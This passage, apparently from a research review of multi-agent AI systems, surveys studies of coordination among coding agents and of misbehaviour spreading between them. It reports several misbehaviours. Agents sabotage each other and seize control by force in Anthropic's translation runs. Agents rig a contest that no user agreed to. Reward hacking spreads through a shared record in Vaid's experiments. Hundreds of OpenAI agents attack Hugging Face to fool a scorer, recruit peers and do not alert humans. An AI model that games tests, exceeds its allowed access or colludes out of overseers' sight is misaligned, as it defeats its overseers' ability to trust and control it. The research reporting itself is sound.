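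Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because the agents hardly worked on the same files. Anthropic measured this overlap as the share of code in an agent's files that came from other agents, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more. For example, an agent that wrote 90 lines of one of two 100-line files and 10 lines of the other would score 18 per cent. Only Sonnet 5 combined a fairly high score with a high share of merged requests.

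None of the games was good. Whatever the model or instructions, they ran at speeds unsuited to people and had interfaces that were very hard to understand. Merged requests show that the agents' changes fitted together, but they don't measure the quality of the resulting game.

Agents can also conflict when they work on separate files. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of pull requests from coding agents. In 47.3 per cent of the conflicts, the two agents had not edited any of the same files. This can happen when the agents start from different versions of the project, because a merge also has to reconcile the differences between those versions.

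*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work for different people on the same code. In one example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option to sort it in reverse. Each agent can do its task by rewriting the same line, but the two rewrites conflict, even though a single line could satisfy both people. The researchers call such tasks contradictory. In complementary tasks, the changes may merge without conflict but fail to work together, for instance because one agent's code produces a list and the other's expects a dictionary, a different data format.

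The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 agents satisfied both requests, across 85 pairs of tasks.

| Set-up | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
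| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |

Knowing about the other agent made no statistically significant difference. Messages helped little and raised the cost. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools showed the same broad pattern.

When a single agent failed, its code usually didn't do what was asked. When two agents working at once failed on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests in 58 per cent of cases, but no way of combining the two passed both sets of tests. Sometimes the agents agreed on a correct joint design in their messages but failed because each left the merging to the other.

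Taking turns solves much of the problem for two agents, but with a hundred, each would have to wait for 99 others. The order also matters. With the open-weight models, both requests in a contradictory pair succeeded in 60 per cent of cases when one particular agent went first and 46 per cent when the other did. The second agent overwrote the first one's work in 30 per cent of hand-offs when agents could see the history of earlier edits, and in 15 per cent when they could not. In the transcripts, the second agent seemed to mistake the first one's edits for failed attempts at its own task.

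*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with older models. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four, a drop of about a third with each additional agent.

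Messages reduced merge conflicts in that study but did not significantly improve success. Agents that told each other which lines they would edit could avoid overlapping edits, but their code might still not work together. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs closely and found that the most common cause, in 42 per cent of them, was that one agent had clearly explained its plans and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.

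### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Sometimes the tasks themselves are incompatible. Anthropic had three copies of a model translate the same program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

All the models tested soon fell into a positive feedback loop of escalation that began with a misunderstanding. An agent found its work undone and assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing it, when the other agent was only following its own instructions. The first agent then protected its work and sabotaged the others' work. This gave them a real reason to think it hostile, and their retaliation seemed to confirm its suspicion.

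Anthropic counted three ways the episodes settled: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In many successful runs, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, undid the damage and asked a human to step in.

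In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce only after one had won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can act forcefully sooner.

This was a conflict because the agents could use only one language. A message revealing the clash could end the misunderstanding but couldn't satisfy all three users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents chose the language by holding a contest for the fastest version. The agent assigned Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust was likely to win. The losing agents then gave up the tasks their users had set, although no user had agreed to the contest.

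### When more agents help

Anthropic also reports a success, in which 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. The swarm found 266 flaws, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21.

The swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but much of that difference came from how Anthropic set up the comparison. The swarm used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the swarm found about three times as many flaws per token. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that the independent agents had been directed to examine. In the core code alone, the swarm found about one and a half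 times as many flaws per token, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

The swarm's coordination may still have been useful. The agents built their own tools, specialised in particular types of flaw and chose where to search, and they used some of the tokens on code outside the core. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the methods complemented each other. A fair test would give independent agents the same budget and the same freedom to choose where to look.

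Other multi-agent successes also depend partly on using more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's research tool, which scored 90.2 per cent higher on an internal test with several agents than with one, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI still considers using several agents a real advantage, because a single agent may be unable to make good use of that much text at once.

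*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies and keeping the computing budget the same. The table gives average success rates, with the range across the four kinds of team.

| Task | One agent | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | up to 63.1% |
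| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 17.0–34.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4–51.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another studies the company's official filings, and a coordinator combines their findings. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

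Across tasks, teams did about as well as single agents on average. Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still used part of the budget. The models date from 2025, and each software result comes from only 20 problems, so the threshold is a rough guide.

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) analysed more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents that all used the same model. As the groups grew, agents split up tasks and contradicted each other more, but their merging of results did not increase as fast. Ideas that attracted attention early also tended to attract more later, as in Pólya's urn. Success rates improved when the researchers made agents merge their results each time too much unmerged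 work had built up, and the gains were largest where merging had fallen furthest behind.

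## Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents that work together read one another's code, notes and messages, and they can copy bad habits as well as useful ideas. One bad habit is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. For example, if a faulty test requires a program to return 5 for 2 + 2, an agent can pass it by adding a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2.

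### When copying grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person infects. For cheating, R is the average number of other agents each cheating agent leads to cheat. Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1.

Suppose six other agents read each agent's work, and each has a 10 per cent chance of copying a cheat it finds there. R is then 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. One cheat leads to 0.6 copies on average, those lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1.5 copies. If the chance of copying is 25 per cent, R is 1.5, and the tenth generation alone contains about 58 copies on average. As with the booksellers' prices, the threshold is a product equal to 1, here the number of readers times the chance that each copies. Even with R at 1.5, there is an 18 per cent chance that none of the six readers copies the first cheat, so whether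 an outbreak starts depends partly on luck. Growth eventually slows because fewer honest agents are left.

Many agents can also cheat without copying anyone. If 1,000 copies of one model face the same impossible task and each has a 30 per cent chance of cheating, about 300 will cheat even though R is zero. Removing the first cheater could stop an outbreak of copying, but here it would not affect the others, and the designer would have to fix the task. The number of cheaters alone doesn't show whether agents are copying each other.

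### Planting a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated copying from independent cheating by controlling what agents could see. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for each round it took part in. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used for most of the experiments.

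Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code that their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. The record was empty in the first round, so agents had nobody to copy, but 33 per cent of them still cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence that only the teams had been given, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

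Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap could arise because teams with only honest work in their records were working on problems that were harder to cheat on. Vaid ruled this out in later experiments by planting the record, using code from a real cheater and changing one feature at a time. The table shows how often agents cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the record.

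| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column measures independent cheating, and the difference between the first two columns measures the effect of seeing a cheat. In a team of four, three teammates would see each cheat. One cheat would therefore cause about 3 × 0.52 = 1.6 more with Luna, 2.3 with GPT-4.1 and 1.2 with Terra. By this rough measure, R is above 1 for all three models, although Luna agents often cheat without seeing another agent do it.

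Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never cheated. When an accepted cheat was visible, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models or settings. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Permission or method

A teammate's accepted cheat could influence an agent by making cheating seem permitted or by showing the agent how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its recorded outcome. Agents copied the cheat 96 per cent of the time when the record marked it as accepted. They still copied it 68 per cent of the time when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Most also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected.

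In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code instead of relying on the tests. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record (34 per cent) also cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it.

Both explanations seem to be partly right. The difference between 96 and 68 per cent supports the permission explanation, as does the effect of the single sentence about acceptance when there was no cheat to copy. The high rate of copying after a rejection supports the method explanation, because each agent had found that correct code failed, while the record contained code that passed. How the cheat was written also mattered, as agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

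Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes; the rates were then 39 and 32 per cent. The habit lasted mainly within a single conversation. Vaid's experiments used models with fixed weights, so they don't show what would happen if developers trained a model on records containing accepted cheats.

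### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid tested whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, which wasn't marked as accepted or rejected. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat.

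On one problem, the share of these agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

Copying the planted agent can't explain all of this. Eleven per cent of 191 is about 21 agents, and the planted agent had only six neighbours, so at least 15 cheated without having seen a cheat. In a follow-up experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. This suggests that news of honest work failing can start cheating in parts of the network that no cheat has reached.

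Those 15 agents are also about 8 per cent of the agents that had no cheating neighbour in that round. The overall figure of 2 per cent is lower, probably because it also covers a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If so, the gap between 44 and 2 per cent partly reflects the difference between the problems, so it overstates the neighbours' influence. A planted cheater doesn't always start an outbreak, as the second problem shows.

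Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in networks with random links and 26 per cent in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, but Vaid notes that the experiment was too small to establish a difference. All the planted cheaters had the same number of neighbours, so the experiment did not test whether cheaters with more neighbours have more influence. They might, because committed agents in the naming game had much more influence at well-connected positions.

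### When warnings work

Honest agents could reduce the spread by warning the others early. In teams where the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. In a larger team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. In the 256-agent networks, cheating after three rounds was at 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without.

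Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, the same kind of warning was much less effective, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated. The warning's position also mattered. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, had almost no effect. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for Luna.

All of these agents worked on programming problems that they couldn't pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The results therefore show how exposure to an existing cheat affects agents, but not how often one would appear and spread in ordinary work.

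### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

An incident at OpenAI the same year gives some idea of what can happen outside a designed experiment. In July, the company had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each was meant to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the records. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI said the figure of 700 was accurate, according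 to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked whether others had any ideas. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't actually running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

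The attack grew out of this work, because agents hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from the platform and another posted it on the board. Within hours, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent. Agents that discovered the board during this period joined the attack very quickly.

To find out why, Wijk and colleagues had AI models analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one motive. Of the 100, 97 wanted to learn about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

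Seeing other agents take part could also override an agent's doubts. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the result. Certain agents recruited participants for these experiments, looking for agents with little computing budget left and pressing them to take part. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

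Messages from peers occasionally restrained agents. One agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher to get access to some data, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. At least one agent refused to join the attack. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

A message board also makes it much easier for R to exceed 1. If 500 agents read each message, each reader's chance of copying only has to be above 0.2 per cent, compared with 17 per cent when an agent has six readers.

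The investigators had only six days on site, and OpenAI limited the questions they could examine and could redact non-public information. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and this model ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. Nearly all the other agents ran a model that the investigators couldn't test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype not intended for release.

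### Had the agents already decided to cheat?

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, doubts that the incident shows how strongly misbehaviour spreads. Agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Those that found it may have been unusually open to its influence because it helped to justify what they were already doing. This could also explain why none of them reported the others.

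The investigation, which was not yet available when Anderson wrote, supports this in part. The agents that found the board had usually received an impossible task and were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents were also a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched. So although over 90 per cent of the agents on the board joined the attack, the share might have been different if all the agents had seen the same messages. The investigators studied only agents that used the board, so they had no comparison group.

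However, a prior inclination to cheat doesn't explain the timing. These agents had been looking for ways to cheat for up to three days, and most turned to Hugging Face only after one agent's discovery appeared on the board. The message changed what they did, even if they were already willing to cheat.

It is harder to tell whether they were following their peers or responding independently to useful information. Anderson distinguishes between misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent and misbehaviour triggered by something in an environment the agents share. Since about 95 per cent of the agents ran the same model, they could all have read the same message and made the same choice regardless of what the others did. The reasons they gave fit this possibility, because far more mentioned the scorer than mentioned helping peers. But a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced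 it, and the agents that accepted assignments were certainly responding to one another.

A smaller change on the board shows that both processes can occur together. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first. The idea then spread, and at least one later agent examined an existing mailbox and deliberately copied the design. The investigators could tell invention from copying because they had the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

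Vaid's experiments similarly support the view that both prior inclination and exposure matter for cheating. Between 9 and 44 per cent of agents cheated with no example to follow, and seeing an accepted cheat raised those rates by 41 to 77 percentage points. To measure the two effects in a case like the July incident, researchers could give agents the same impossible tasks and randomly assign the agents to an empty board, a board with only honest messages or a board with cheats.

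### Ideas that spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about a related risk. They studied ideas that, once adopted, prompt agents to spread them. Some were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. They had a language model write many versions of each idea and repeatedly modify the ones that spread best.

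In one experiment, an agent with such an idea joined five others on a coding project. In another, agents met in pairs and kept only their files after each conversation, so an idea could keep spreading only if it led an agent to write it down and then pass it on to the next one. Among messages that asked agents to do something, such as post an advertisement, the most successful ones infected the next agent in about half of the meetings. At that rate, R is above 1 if each infected agent meets more than two others.

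The spread was easy to reduce, however. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection, even against messages the researchers had tried to adapt to the warning. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. Agents with a task to do were less likely to spread an idea, mostly because they focused on the work and failed to mention it. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted completely. On a simulated social network, the same methods failed to produce a message that kept spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

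These results are compatible with Vaid's because the two studies tested different kinds of spread. To spread a mind virus, an agent has to take up a goal unrelated to its task and then spend effort persuading others. A cheat in a shared record helps an agent with the task it already has, and the next agent sees it just by reading the record. Having work to do therefore protects an agent from the virus but gives it a reason to copy the cheat. The July incident involved both kinds of spread, because the agents were trying to pass their own tests and also deliberately recruited others.

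The warnings differed too. Papadopoulos and colleagues put theirs in the agent's standing instructions and included a description of how such ideas spread. Vaid's agents had a standing rule against cheating, but it didn't mention teammates who might break it, and the warnings came from other agents during the work. A standing warning not to copy teammates' cheats might therefore work better, but neither study tested one.

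Vaid suggests that systems should mark code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and that warnings should reach the team before the code is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, since agents can't copy code they never see, but Vaid leaves that for future experiments.
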